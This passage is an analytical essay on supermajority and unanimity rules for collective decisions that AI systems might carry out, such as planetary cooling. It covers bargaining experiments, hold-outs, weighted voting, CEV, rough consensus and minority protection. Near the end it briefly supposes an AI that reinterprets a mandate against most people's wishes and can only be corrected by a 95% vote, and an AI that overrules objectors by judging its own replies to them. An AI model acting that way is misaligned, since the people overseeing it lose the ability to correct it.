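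Other laboratory experiments test whether a group reaches a Pareto-optimal decision, one that can't be changed to benefit someone without harming someone else. *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2014) found that majority-rule groups reached such decisions sooner than unanimity groups and were more likely to have one when the game ended. They were no quicker to abandon one once they had it. Defenders of unanimity had expected it to do better because it blocks any change that harms someone. An earlier conference version of the paper (2009) reports that complete information did not change the main result. This weakens the hope that an AI could remove unanimity's disadvantage just by telling everyone what everyone else wants.

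Taking longer to reach agreement is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose three people can share £30 now or £40 if they wait, and each expects a third of the £40, or £13.33. Under majority rule, two of them can take £15 each now and leave the third with nothing, so the group loses £10 by settling early. Under unanimity, each of the three would need at least £13.33 to settle now, and £30 isn't enough, so they wait. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this theory and found that unanimity was more efficient than majority rule in the conditions where the theory predicts it. Waiting might also be worthwhile for a decision on planetary cooling, if a few more years of research would show which regions stand to lose rain.

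### Groups that choose their own threshold

Most of these experiments compare only majority rule and unanimity. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let 17 groups of five choose how many votes a decision would need, from one to five. Each group had to pick a point on a grid. Every member started a round with $30 and lost more the farther the chosen point was from her favourite. A proposer collected votes one at a time, and the group paid a fee for each vote. Members chose the threshold before they saw anyone's favourite point, much as Buchanan and Tullock imagined people choosing a constitution.

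The experimenters varied the fee from $0.50 to $2 a vote and the loss from 10 to 50 cents per unit of distance. On average, members wanted to require 2.18 votes out of five when votes were expensive and little was at stake, and 3.66 when votes were cheap and a lot was at stake. No group ever chose unanimity. Seven of the 153 rounds ended without a decision, all under a threshold of three or four votes.

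The students moved in the direction Buchanan and Tullock predicted, but not very far. Between those two extremes, the cost of asking fell 20-fold relative to the harm. For a drop that size, the square-root formula in the worked example would cut the share of people who can be outvoted by a factor of about 4.5, but the students' average choice cut it by about half, from 56% to 27%. The comparison is loose because the fees in the game did not follow the formula's curve and a group of five has few thresholds to choose from. Still, it suggests that making agreement easier to reach would not automatically lead people to require much more of it.

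### From seven people to eight billion

None of these groups was large enough to test the thresholds being discussed for AI. In a group of seven, a 95% rule is the same as unanimity. It differs from unanimity only in groups of at least 20 people, and a 99% rule only in groups of at least 100.

The games also leave out most of what people fight about. The students in Miller and Vanberg's games all wanted money, which they could divide into small amounts, and any positive share left them better off than nothing. Nobody risked a serious loss, such as a harvest, or had a moral or religious stake in the £20. The students could not talk to each other or form lasting alliances. Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that their game excludes parts of real legislative bargaining, such as meetings with lobbyists and voters.

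The experiments show that agreement can fail even without these difficulties. Everyone in the £20 game stood to gain from a deal, yet three in ten proposals failed under unanimity. Participants also quickly learned to leave someone out when the rule allowed it. Neither result gives a value for d, the decision cost, in a world vote, though real conflict would presumably raise it.

### Drafting and asking with AI

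Some of the work of reaching agreement is clerical. Somebody has to find out what people think, write a proposal, translate it, explain it and revise it when it fails. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) identifies the need for trained facilitators and the limits of human attention as the main obstacles to good discussions in large groups. Language models might help with both.

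The best-known attempt to use AI to help groups agree is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. Members of a group write down their opinions on a topic. A language model drafts 16 statements meant to express what they have in common, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks the winner from these predicted rankings. The system does this four times, and then the members themselves rank the four winners. Chooi and colleagues report that Tessler's team tested the system in the context of a citizens' assembly and found that members' beliefs moved towards a common position.

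That is encouraging, but agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing to an action that will deprive some people of rainfall. A system that writes statements people will accept may also persuade people to accept them. Chooi and colleagues' more specific worry is that the machine's voting rule lets a slight majority override everyone else. If the machine had to choose among 99 neutral statements, which voters saw as interchangeable, and one that insulted a minority, a slight majority who preferred the insult could make that statement win.

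One proposal is to give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A statement can't win if 30% of the participants all prefer the same 70% of possible statements to it. A group of 1% can rule out a statement only if all its members rank it below the same 99% of the alternatives. This veto is much weaker than that of a blocking minority, which can stop any proposal.

Chooi and colleagues' method draws random drafts and asks randomly chosen voters which draft in a set they like least. With a tolerance of 5%, it needs roughly 400 drafts and 400 such questions, and with a tolerance of 1% it needs roughly 10,000 of each, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. The most useful result for a world vote is that these numbers don't depend on the size of the population. The method was tested on preferences that a chatbot made up for fictional people, so nobody yet knows how well it works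 with real people.

A statement of this kind always exists, however divided the voters are. Finding one means that no group has a strong enough objection under the proportional rule, not that 95% of people would vote for it.

### What cheaper agreement does to the threshold

In the worked example, the best threshold q satisfied 1 − q = √(d/E), where d is the cost of reaching agreement and E is the external cost at the bottom of the scale. With E at 25 times d, the best threshold was 80%. If AI cuts d to a quarter, E becomes 100 times d, the share who can be outvoted falls from 20% to 10%, and the best threshold rises to 90%. Each further halving of that share requires cutting d to a quarter again.

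| Decision cost compared with the start (illustrative) | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| the same | 80% |
| one quarter | 90% |
| 1/16 | 95% |
| 1/400 | 99% |
| 1/40,000 | 99.9% |

AI can justify a 99% rule by lowering the cost of agreement only if it removes nearly all of that cost. Suppose half of the cost, d, is clerical work and the other half is bargaining. If AI eliminates only the clerical half, the best threshold rises from 80% to about 86%. Even if nine-tenths of the cost is clerical, the threshold rises only to about 94%.

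Sending a ballot to 8 billion people costs the same whether 60% or 99% of them must say yes, so cheaper ballots make it worthwhile to hold more votes but give no reason to set a higher threshold. The case for a higher threshold depends on reducing costs that grow with the threshold, such as the extra drafts needed to win over the last few per cent. AI could plausibly reduce those. In the simulations by Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, quicker and better drafts brought the best threshold close to unanimity.

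### Agents that bargain for people

A more ambitious idea is to give each person an AI agent that is informed about her circumstances, reads every proposal and negotiates for her. Billions of agents could complete many rounds of negotiation quickly. But a loyal agent would have the same reason to refuse a low offer as the Oxford students did, and under a unanimity rule it would also have reason to exaggerate how well its client would do without a deal.

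Faster bargaining may even lead agents to refuse more offers. Miller and Vanberg cite an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues in which first proposals failed more often when delay did not shrink the money at stake. If another round takes almost no time or money, agents have little reason to accept the first reasonable offer, so they might spend part of the time they save on more haggling.

In their chapter on the costs of decision-making, Buchanan and Tullock argue that reducing the amount at stake in each bargain makes hard bargaining less profitable. Two traders who exchange a few apples and coconuts at a time have less to gain from bluffing at each step than if they tried to settle everything at once. An AI that drafts agreements quickly could divide the cooling programme into small annual increases, each with its own compensation and vote. Human negotiators could rarely manage so many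 separate agreements. The approach works less well if people can see the whole sequence coming, because someone who wants a large payment can hold up the first step as easily as the whole programme.

### A theorem about how much talk agreement needs

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses computer science to study the cost of agreement. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states of the world, and a function gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until their estimates of the value differ by no more than ε on every task, except with a small probability δ.

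Nayebi proves that they will get there after a number of messages of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. The first term also grows in proportion to D, which can be very large. A situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states. If the agents started with the same beliefs, as an earlier result for two agents assumes, the number of messages would not depend on D.

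This formula is an upper bound on the number of messages needed, so a better method might need fewer. Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that nothing can speed up the process when the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large. The theorem assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power who want to cooperate. With limited computing power and noisy messages, the resources needed to reach agreement grow exponentially in the number of agents, the number of tasks and the size of the task space.

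Nayebi's theorem requires a more demanding kind of agreement than a world vote does, so it doesn't show that such a vote is impossible. Its agents must all end up with nearly the same estimate of how good each outcome is, whereas voters only have to say yes or no. Two people can support a cooling plan for different reasons while disagreeing about how much good it will do. The theorem also requires every pair of agents to agree, so it doesn't show how much easier it would be to reach a 95% threshold.

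Even among ideal cooperators, the known bound on how much talk agreement requires grows much faster than the population. This counts against replacing voting with an AI that talks with everyone until humanity shares one view of what is best. Voting on a few well-defined proposals avoids most of that talk, which is another reason to ask the whole world to decide only a few questions.

### Costs that AI may not be able to cut

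Better drafting won't win over everyone who says no. Hold-outs can keep haggling however clear the proposal is. A farmer who expects a cooling plan to make the monsoon fail already understands the plan, so a flawless translation won't change her vote. A different plan might, if it pays her enough or spares her region, and AI could help find one if it exists. If the interests conflict and no payment would be acceptable, faster negotiation only helps the parties learn sooner that they can't agree.

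The human attention needed to reach agreement is also hard to reduce. If each of 8 billion people spent ten minutes on one proposal, the total would be 1.3 billion hours, or about 670,000 years of full-time work. Buchanan and Tullock did not include the effort of making up one's own mind in decision cost, but a person choosing a rule for AI decisions would have to count it. AI agents could do the reading for people, but then the agents' judgement would decide the vote.

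Time matters most in an emergency. Suppose an AI detects early signs of a crop failure that it could prevent by acting within a week. It can write the proposal in seconds and translate it into every language, but people still need to hear about it, decide whether to trust it and talk it over with others. If that takes six weeks, the decision will come too late to save the crops.

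## Does near-unanimity stop a few people from holding everyone else hostage?

AI may make agreement quicker to reach without making hold-outs more willing to agree. Lowering the threshold to slightly below unanimity lets the rest of the group act without them. Whether this is enough depends on how many people refuse at once and what happens if the vote fails.

### Consent that others can replace

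Buchanan and Tullock expect the time and effort needed to reach a decision to fall sharply as soon as the threshold drops below 100%, because the group can then seek someone else's agreement if a member refuses. To separate this effect from the number of people who must agree, they compare a group of 51 who must all agree with a group of 100 in which any 51 are enough. Both groups need 51 people to agree, but only the larger one can turn to someone else when a member asks for too much.

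A zoning rule that lets 20% of neighbouring owners block a change prevents one stubborn owner from holding up everyone else only if that owner has trouble finding allies.

Critics of a similar rule in Texas complain that objectors can find enough allies too easily. Owners of 20% of the land within 200 feet of a proposed zoning change can file a protest, and the change then needs three-quarters of the city council instead of a simple majority. On a council of 11 that means nine votes, so three members could stop it. If the strip contains 20 equal lots, the owners of four can file. Because the 20% is measured by land area, one owner with a very large lot might be able to file alone. Opponents call the rule the "tyrant's veto", according to Austin Monitor's *Texas lawmakers finalize bill limiting property owners right to protest new homes* (2025), while its supporters say it gives homeowners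 a say in what goes up next door. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours looser zoning, counts 20 states where a small group of neighbours can raise the threshold in this way.

The Texas Legislature weakened the rule for new housing, effective September 2025. Objections to additional homes must now come from owners of 60% of the adjoining land to affect the vote, and even then the change needs only a majority of the full council. For most other changes, objections from owners of 20% of the land still trigger a three-quarters vote.

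Many of the Texas protesters probably just didn't want flats next door, and the reports don't say how many wanted a payment. The case still shows a weakness in Buchanan and Tullock's example. Their stubborn owner is isolated only if his neighbours don't share his interest, and people on the same street often have the same interests.

### Six people out of a hundred

Suppose 100 villagers are deciding whether to build a well that would be worth $10 to each of them. Under unanimity, a single hold-out could demand almost $990, the total that the other 99 stand to gain. If only 95 must agree, she has no bargaining power, because the project passes without her. Three hold-outs have none either, since the other 97 villagers are enough to approve it.

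If six refuse together, only 94 are left and the project fails, so the six have regained the full veto. Together they could demand up to $940, the whole gain of the other villagers, or about $157 for each of the six.

However, their position is fragile, because the sponsors of the well need to win back only one of the six and could offer $20 to whoever changes sides first. Each hold-out must then choose between a guaranteed $20 and a share of a much larger sum that disappears if any of the other five accepts. Unless they trust one another or can sign a binding agreement, one of them will probably take the $20. Ten hold-outs would be harder to break up, because the sponsors would have to win over five of them. A secret ballot would make a bloc harder to hold together, since its members couldn't check how the others had voted, but it would also prevent the sponsors from checking whom to pay.

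In a world vote at 95%, a blocking minority needs more than 400 million people. That many strangers will not find each other by chance and agree to hold out for money. Existing organisations could coordinate them, above all governments that can tell their citizens how to vote. If people use AI agents to negotiate on their behalf, as some hope, the agents could also look for other hold-outs as efficiently as they look for compromises. Hundreds of millions of agents running on the same model might refuse the same offer for the same reason, without communicating.

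### Slack

The well still passes when one person holds out, because more villagers support it than the rule requires. This margin, called slack, is the share of people who sincerely support a proposal minus the threshold q. Hold-outs count as sincere supporters because the proposal would benefit them and they refuse only to get more. If all 100 villagers would gain from the well and 95 must agree, the slack is five percentage points, and it takes six hold-outs to block the well.

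Sincere opponents reduce the number of hold-outs needed to block a proposal. If four of the 100 villagers believe the well would disturb a burial ground and will vote no whatever anyone offers them, sincere support falls to 96, one vote more than the 95 required. Two hold-outs can then block the well, because their refusal leaves 94 votes.

| Sincere opponents (out of 100, with 95 needed) | Slack | Hold-outs needed to block |
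|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 6 |
| 2 | 3 points | 4 |
| 4 | 1 point | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 point | none, because the vote fails anyway |

If five of 100 people sincerely oppose a proposal that needs 95 votes, each of the 95 supporters has a veto, and bargaining among them is as hard as it would be under unanimity. If the threshold q is a share of everyone rather than only of those who vote, people who never answer have the same effect as opponents.

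Slack also shows how low a threshold must be to withstand a particular bloc of holdouts. If a group expects 3% sincere opposition, and the largest bloc likely to hold out contains 4% of voters, the threshold can be no higher than 93%. In a world vote with a 99% threshold, a proposal with 99.2% sincere support would have a slack of 0.2 points, or about 16 million people. That is fewer than live in the Netherlands, so one medium-sized government could block the proposal by getting its citizens to hold out.

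A proposal's sponsors won't know its slack in advance, because a hold-out has good reason to pose as a sincere opponent. In the village, the sponsors might offer money to someone who is worried about the burial ground, offend her, and gain nothing. Or they might redesign the well to meet an objection that the person raising it doesn't believe. A lower threshold spares them some of these mistakes, because they don't have to win over everyone.

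### Votes with weights

The arithmetic so far is based on one vote per person. International bodies often give some members many more votes than others, and a member with a large enough share can veto a decision alone, even under a supermajority rule.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has 191 member countries. Their votes depend mainly on quotas that partly reflect the size of their economies. Most decisions of its Board of Governors need half the votes, but some important ones need 85%. The United States has 831,394 votes, or 16.49% of the total (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The other 190 members together have 83.51%, so they cannot pass the decisions that need 85% without the United States.

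No other country can block a decision alone, because that takes more than 15% of the votes. Japan (6.14%) and China (6.08%) fall short even together, but they could block a decision if Germany (5.31%) joined them.

Petróczy measures power with the Banzhaf index, which is a member's share of all the cases in which one member's departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. With a threshold of 50%, the United States has 23.26% of this power, well above its share of votes. With a threshold of 85% it has 2.91%, the same to two decimal places as Japan, China and Germany. The United States still has a veto at 85%, but the few coalitions that can win usually do so by such a small margin that losing Japan would also defeat nearly all of them. The index shows how many members come close to having a veto at a high threshold. It cannot show how often anyone would block a decision, because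 it treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, and real governments do not vote that way.

A higher threshold also makes it harder for the IMF to pass proposals. Under a 50% rule, about half of all possible coalitions could pass one. Petróczy finds that the share falls to 26% at a threshold of 58%, and to 20% at 60%. The threshold that best aligns voting power with vote shares is 58% or 60%, depending on the measure. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the voting power, close to its share of the votes.

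Countries with a veto tend to keep it. The United States has let its voting share fall over the years to make room for new members, but it has protected its veto over major policy decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply* reports that American and other Western officials have held back changes that would give China a larger share at the IMF and the World Bank, citing what they describe as a lack of consensus among members and a lack of transparency from China.

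The 85% rule is also hard to change. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, amending the IMF's founding treaty takes the consent of three-fifths of the members, who must together hold 85% of the votes. More than two-fifths of the countries can therefore block an amendment however few votes they have, and the United States keeps its veto.

The veto's effect on concessions is harder to judge. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* describes how the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration. But the United States has also committed more than $180 billion to the IMF and could threaten to leave, so this case doesn't show how much US influence comes from the voting rule.

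If governments voted on AI decisions with weights based on population, India and China would each have about 17.5% of the votes and a veto under any threshold of 85% or more. Neither would have one under Weitzman's 75% rule for cooling the planet. Giving every individual a separate vote would formally remove these vetoes, but a government would still have one in practice if its citizens could not vote against its wishes.

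### People who want others to suffer

A hold-out wants something the others can give her, and usually prefers a deal to no deal. Some people might instead value others' suffering for its own sake. They matter to the debate over AI because one proposed way of combining people's wishes would give a few such people enormous power.

The proposal is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Arbital refers to a "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In the version for AI, each person has a delegate who represents what that person would want on reflection. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning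 equal to its share of the votes, although the AI will not actually hold one. This gives small groups something to trade when a narrow majority could otherwise ignore everyone else.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. If the fanatics' delegates vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, the other delegates must act as if it had a small chance of happening. The heretics' delegates will agree to a lesser but certain punishment to remove that chance. The severity of that punishment is limited only by how much worse the AI could make the alternative, and a very capable AI could make it far worse. The result is a catastrophe for nearly everyone, even though every delegate has represented their client faithfully.

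Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposed that 1% of people would prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the others and nothing is worth 0, a lottery with a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. The other 99% would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% can take the whole future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start the negotiation from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out his proposal.

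The same Arbital page had earlier described the influence of small groups with strong objections as a benefit, since they might, for example, stop an AI from allowing cruelty to animals. But the parliament gives extra weight to anyone who cares a great deal, including people who strongly want to cause harm.

Cederborg's argument needs only a tiny number of people who would still want to torture heretics after learning all the facts and thinking them through. There may be no such people, in which case the parliament would contain no fanatics and the problem would disappear, but nobody knows how such reflection would turn out for billions of people.

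### What inaction changes

The fanatics' power comes from the fallback if negotiations fail. In the lottery, the fallback gives them a chance to decide what happens to everyone. Yudkowsky calls this baseline a "random dictator". If the rule is instead a fixed threshold with inaction as the fallback, the AI does nothing when negotiations fail. The fanatics can vote for hell, but hell needs 95% or 99% of the votes, so they can't credibly threaten to create it.

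A few people can still threaten to block something good if there are enough of them or the slack is small enough. The others would then refuse any deal that left them worse off than inaction. This table gives illustrative figures for the worst result the other 99% would accept, on the same scale, where heaven is 1 and inaction is 0.

| How bad hell is | Random-dictator lottery | Inaction, and the 1% can block | Inaction, and the 1% cannot block |
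|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad as heaven is good | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 times | −0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | −9.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 times | −99.01 | 0 | 1 |

In the lottery, the possible loss grows with the worst thing the AI could do, which has no effect on the result when the fallback is inaction. If hell is only ten times as bad as heaven is good, the others are better off in the lottery than facing a group that can block decisions. So the inaction fallback limits what spiteful people can extract, and a threshold that allows enough dissenters stops them from extracting anything.

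This reply to Cederborg works less well when inaction is a disaster. Suppose crops will fail unless the AI acts, and doing nothing is worth −50 on the same scale. A group that can block may then push the others down to almost −50. If its members want the others to go hungry, they may prefer the famine to any payment. In that case, only slack protects the others, and a proposal to prevent a famine may have less of it than its sponsors hope, since people disagree about remedies even when they agree about the danger.

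The meaning of inaction also changes once a programme is running. If the AI has been cooling the planet for ten years, a failed vote to continue could mean either carrying on or stopping. Stopping suddenly would quickly bring back the warming that the cooling had masked, so anyone able to block a renewal could make a much more serious threat than at the first vote. The first proposal should therefore specify what happens if a later one fails, for example a slow reduction over several decades.

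Cederborg thought that removing the lottery was not enough, because any solid majority, however narrow, could then use the AI to do anything it liked to everyone else. A 95% threshold makes such a majority harder to assemble, but it still leaves 5% whose votes nobody needs. Fanatics who held the deciding votes could offer them in return for harm to people in that 5%, and the rest of the 95% might agree. He proposed limiting which wishes about a person the AI may act on.

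### Asking for reasons

A threshold counts every refusal equally, whether it comes from a farmer who fears drought, a neighbour who wants a payment or a fanatic who wants heretics punished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to distinguish between such objections. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that its groups are supposed to work by "rough consensus" rather than majority rule.

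At an IETF meeting, the chair may ask people to hum if they favour a proposal, then to hum if they oppose it. According to What the Spec's *How the IETF works*, humming shows which way the room leans and how strongly, but gives no number that anyone could treat as a result. The chair is then supposed to find out why people object. BTW Media's *The humming test and the problem of reproducibility* explains that a group may go ahead once it has dealt with every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unhappy.

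According to two section headings in Resnick's document, 100 people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, while five in favour and 100 against might still be. A vote of 100 to five would pass a 95% threshold, but it would not be enough for rough consensus if the five had found a flaw that nobody had answered. And 100 opponents could not block a proposal by numbers alone if the group had already answered all their objections.

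This would help with some of the objectors in the cooling example. A farmer who says the plan will weaken her monsoon has raised an issue the AI must answer, even if nobody else shares her objection. A hold-out has no such objection, though she could make one up. A fanatic could state his reason honestly, and nobody would have to accommodate it. The person who believes humans should not alter the sky is harder to deal with. An engineer can test whether a protocol fails, but no test will settle what respect for the sky requires, so the chair would have to decide whether a polite reply counted as an answer.

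The chair therefore holds much of the power that voters have under a threshold. If the AI that wants to act also judges whether it has answered the objections, it can overrule anyone. If people do the judging, others need to be able to check their work. BTW Media asks whether outsiders can tell from the records why a chair went ahead, which is much harder to check than a vote count.

Rough consensus has not spared the IETF from stubborn minorities either. Resnick describes polarised groups that keep returning to the same disputes, and people who leave believing that consensus has produced terrible compromises to satisfy everyone's "pet peeve". He thinks these are signs that groups have misunderstood the process. One would also expect them if some participants had learned that persistent objection wins concessions.

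An AI could use rough consensus to prepare for a vote instead of replacing it. It could publish each objection with a reply before the vote, and an independent panel could send the plan back if a reply was inadequate. Some sincere opponents would become supporters once the plan met their concerns, which would give it votes to spare and make hold-outs less dangerous. The panel would make mistakes, and these would be more serious than the IETF's, because a company can decline to use an internet standard it dislikes but a farmer can't opt out of a change in the monsoon.

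## Does a high threshold protect the people who are outvoted?

Under a supermajority rule, a farmer who can't opt out of a change in the monsoon can stop it only if enough people vote with her. If a proposal needs a share q of the vote to pass, a group with a share of 1 − q or less can't block it alone, however much its members stand to lose.

### A people of one million

In a world of eight billion people, a proposal can pass a 99.9% threshold with eight million people voting against it. Fiji has slightly fewer than a million inhabitants, so if all of them voted against a cooling plan, they would still be more than seven million votes short of blocking it. A million people are 0.0125% of humanity, so the threshold would have to be above 99.9875% to give a nation of that size its own veto. Any other million people could then hold out for payment.

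People elsewhere may vote to protect a small population. If one in every thousand of them voted against the plan out of sympathy for Fiji, they would add about eight million votes, and the plan would fail. But they would have to hear about the harm and care about it. They are least likely to do so for groups they despise, and those groups have the most to fear from a vote.

### Losing sometimes and losing always

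Suppose an AI puts 20 proposals to the vote. Each gives 95% of people a gain of 1 and the other 5% a loss of 5, and each just passes at a threshold of 95%. If the losers are a random 5% each time, a person can expect to win 19 times and lose once, for a net gain of 14. Only about 1.6% of people would lose four times or more and end up worse off than if the AI had never acted.

If the same 5% lose every time, each of them ends up 100 behind, and everyone else ends up 20 ahead. Whether the losses rotate or fall on the same people, the average gain is 14 and every vote is 95 to 5. These figures are illustrative, but they show that no one could tell the two cases apart from the vote counts alone.

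Buchanan and Tullock's case for accepting less than unanimity does not cover a group that always loses. An AI could look for such groups by measuring the effects of each decision, such as changes in rainfall and harvests, and keeping a record of who bore them. It could then compensate these groups or give their objections more weight next time, but a rule based only on the share of votes in favour would not require it to do either.

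### The case for simple majority

If a threshold cannot protect small groups, it is less clear why people should accept the delays it causes. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds when support shifts towards one of them. A 95% rule does not treat both options alike, because it favours whatever happens if the proposal is rejected.

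In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae considered a person who must choose a voting rule without knowing which proposals will come up. She can lose by supporting a proposal that fails or by opposing one that passes. Rae concluded that simple majority rule makes losing least likely, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. The Rae–Taylor theorem assumes that both kinds of loss are equally bad, that nothing favours inaction over action, and that each person is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of everyone else.

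In the proof, the person choosing the rule is no different from anyone else in advance, so her chance of being disappointed equals the expected share of the group that is disappointed. Suppose that k of the N members support a proposal. Passing it disappoints N − k people, and rejecting it disappoints k, so passing it disappoints fewer people exactly when k is more than half of N. Simple majority therefore disappoints as few people as possible for every value of k. If N is odd, there are no ties, so any other rule does worse for at least one value of k. Since every value has some chance of occurring, simple majority is then the only best rule.

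If each person is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of everyone else, majority rule in a group of three disappoints a given member 25% of the time and unanimity 37.5% of the time. With 101 members, the figures are about 46% and 50%. With 8 billion, they differ by less than one in 200,000, because opinions would split almost exactly in half. Real opinions are not independent, which makes the argument for majority rule stronger. If 70% of people want a proposal, a simple majority rule disappoints the other 30%, while a 95% rule disappoints the 70%.

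The assumption of equal stakes is the easiest to reject. Without it, the best threshold can rise above one half, as in Weitzman's calculation for cooling the planet. For small minorities, the assumption that people are interchangeable matters just as much. Someone who knows she belongs to a 5% group that will always vote against the rest can't assume her chance of disappointment is average, so the theorem gives her no reason to accept majority rule or a 95% rule.

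### Who gains from the status quo

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, later argued that it is logically impossible to make decisions only with everyone's consent. If one person wants a factory to stop polluting and another wants it to continue, one of them must live with an outcome she rejects, whether or not the group votes to act. A veto protects people who like things as they are, but it can't also protect people who are harmed by the status quo.

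Opponents of civil rights bills in the US Senate repeatedly used the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators prevent a vote. A 40% minority of senators is a very different group from a minority that cannot vote freely. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, observe that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights.

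McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, went further and argued that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. Suppose a person knows nothing about her future position and wants to avoid the worst trap, meaning an outcome she can't escape by joining a coalition large enough to replace it. Raising the threshold never opens a way out of a trap, because any coalition that could pass a change under the higher threshold could also pass it under the lower one. But it can create new traps, so the worst trap under a high threshold is at least as bad as the worst under a lower one.

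One of his examples has eight voters in factions of three, three and two, each wanting something different. When five votes are enough, any two factions can pass a proposal together, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. When six are needed, the two larger factions can pass proposals together without the smallest, which has too few votes to block anything and whose support nobody needs. Raising the requirement from five to six, supposedly to protect minorities, therefore leaves the smallest faction with no influence. When seven are needed, the smallest faction can block changes, but so can each of the others, so either of them can keep in place an existing arrangement that hurts it.

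Blocking groups may even defend a status quo that some of their members dislike. McGann cites Laing and Slotznick (1987), who describe five voters who need four votes to change anything. Two of them block a change they would both prefer because they expect it to lead to a later change that is worse for them. Laing and Slotznick also observed this in laboratory experiments. In a world vote on cooling, people who would welcome a small dose might refuse it for fear of a larger one later.

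McGann adds that nobody can be sure what a protected status quo will mean, because technology, social customs or interpretation can change a law's effects while the law itself stays the same. A high threshold also strengthens the body that interprets the law, because the legislature finds it hard to reverse interpretations it dislikes. The danger is greater with an AI. If 95% of people authorise it to "keep rainfall stable" and it later interprets those words in a way that most people oppose, a rule that requires 95% to correct it would let the AI's interpretation stand.

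### How far the objections go

Supporters of supermajority rules can accept May's theorem and still reject simple majority. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that an ordinary supermajority rule treats the two options differently but still treats every voter the same. Rae answers that favouring one option also favours the people who prefer it. Both are right, so the remaining dispute is whether there is a good reason to favour inaction. For an AI's decisions there sometimes is, because stopping a harmful action may not undo it.

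The protection McGann describes comes from the chance to reverse a decision, so it works only for reversible harms. If an AI's plan destroys a people's water supply, a new majority five years later won't help much. The losers also need allies to form a new majority. McGann's evidence includes the Netherlands, Sweden and Austria, where parties elected by proportional representation form changing coalitions, and an excluded party can often break up a coalition by offering one of its members a better deal.

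Buchanan and Tullock argued that a minority in a legislature can protect itself by trading votes. They wrote that a national referendum might deny Southern Democrats free radio time by a simple majority, but that Congress would never do so, because the minority could offer its votes on other matters in return for support. This works only if the minority has votes that others want. In an assembly weighted by population, Fiji would have about one vote in 8,000 to offer.

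The status quo argument is stronger before an AI has acted, when people know roughly what they get if a proposal fails and a high threshold protects them from something that could be much worse. Once the AI has changed the world, the same threshold makes those changes harder to undo. This suggests a high threshold for starting a programme and a much lower one for stopping it. In Weitzman's assembly, for example, a quarter of the votes can lower the level of cooling.

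### Agreement within each group

A rule could instead count agreement separately within groups and require every group to agree, because a proposal that 95% of people support may have no support in a group that makes up the other 5%.

John C. Calhoun, a US senator from South Carolina, gave the best-known defence of such a rule in the first half of the nineteenth century. He thought a law should need approval from a majority of each major interest in society, an arrangement he called a concurrent majority. He wanted to give the slave-holding South a veto over the rest of the country. Enslaved people were a large part of the South's population, but his scheme gave them no voice. The rule protects the groups it recognises, but the people who speak for a group may be oppressing some of its members.

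According to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, European assemblies before the sixteenth century often required the agreement of representatives from each town or county. They sometimes got it by wearing dissenters down, shouting them down, or using threats and force. A veto can therefore make the group that holds it a target for pressure, especially if the group is small.

Polis, an online discussion tool, groups people who vote alike instead of fixing the groups in advance. Participants write short statements and vote on whether they agree with each other's. The software favours statements that every group tends to support. It scores each statement by estimating, for each group, the chance that a member agrees, and then multiplying the estimates together.

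| Statement | Support in the 95% group | Support in the 5% group | Overall support | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 10% | 93.6% | 0.10 |
| Second | 85% | 80% | 84.8% | 0.68 |

Ordinary voting would favour the first statement by almost nine points, but the group-aware score favours the second by a wide margin. That score multiplies the groups' scores together, so a low score in any group pulls down the result.

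### Collective Constitutional AI

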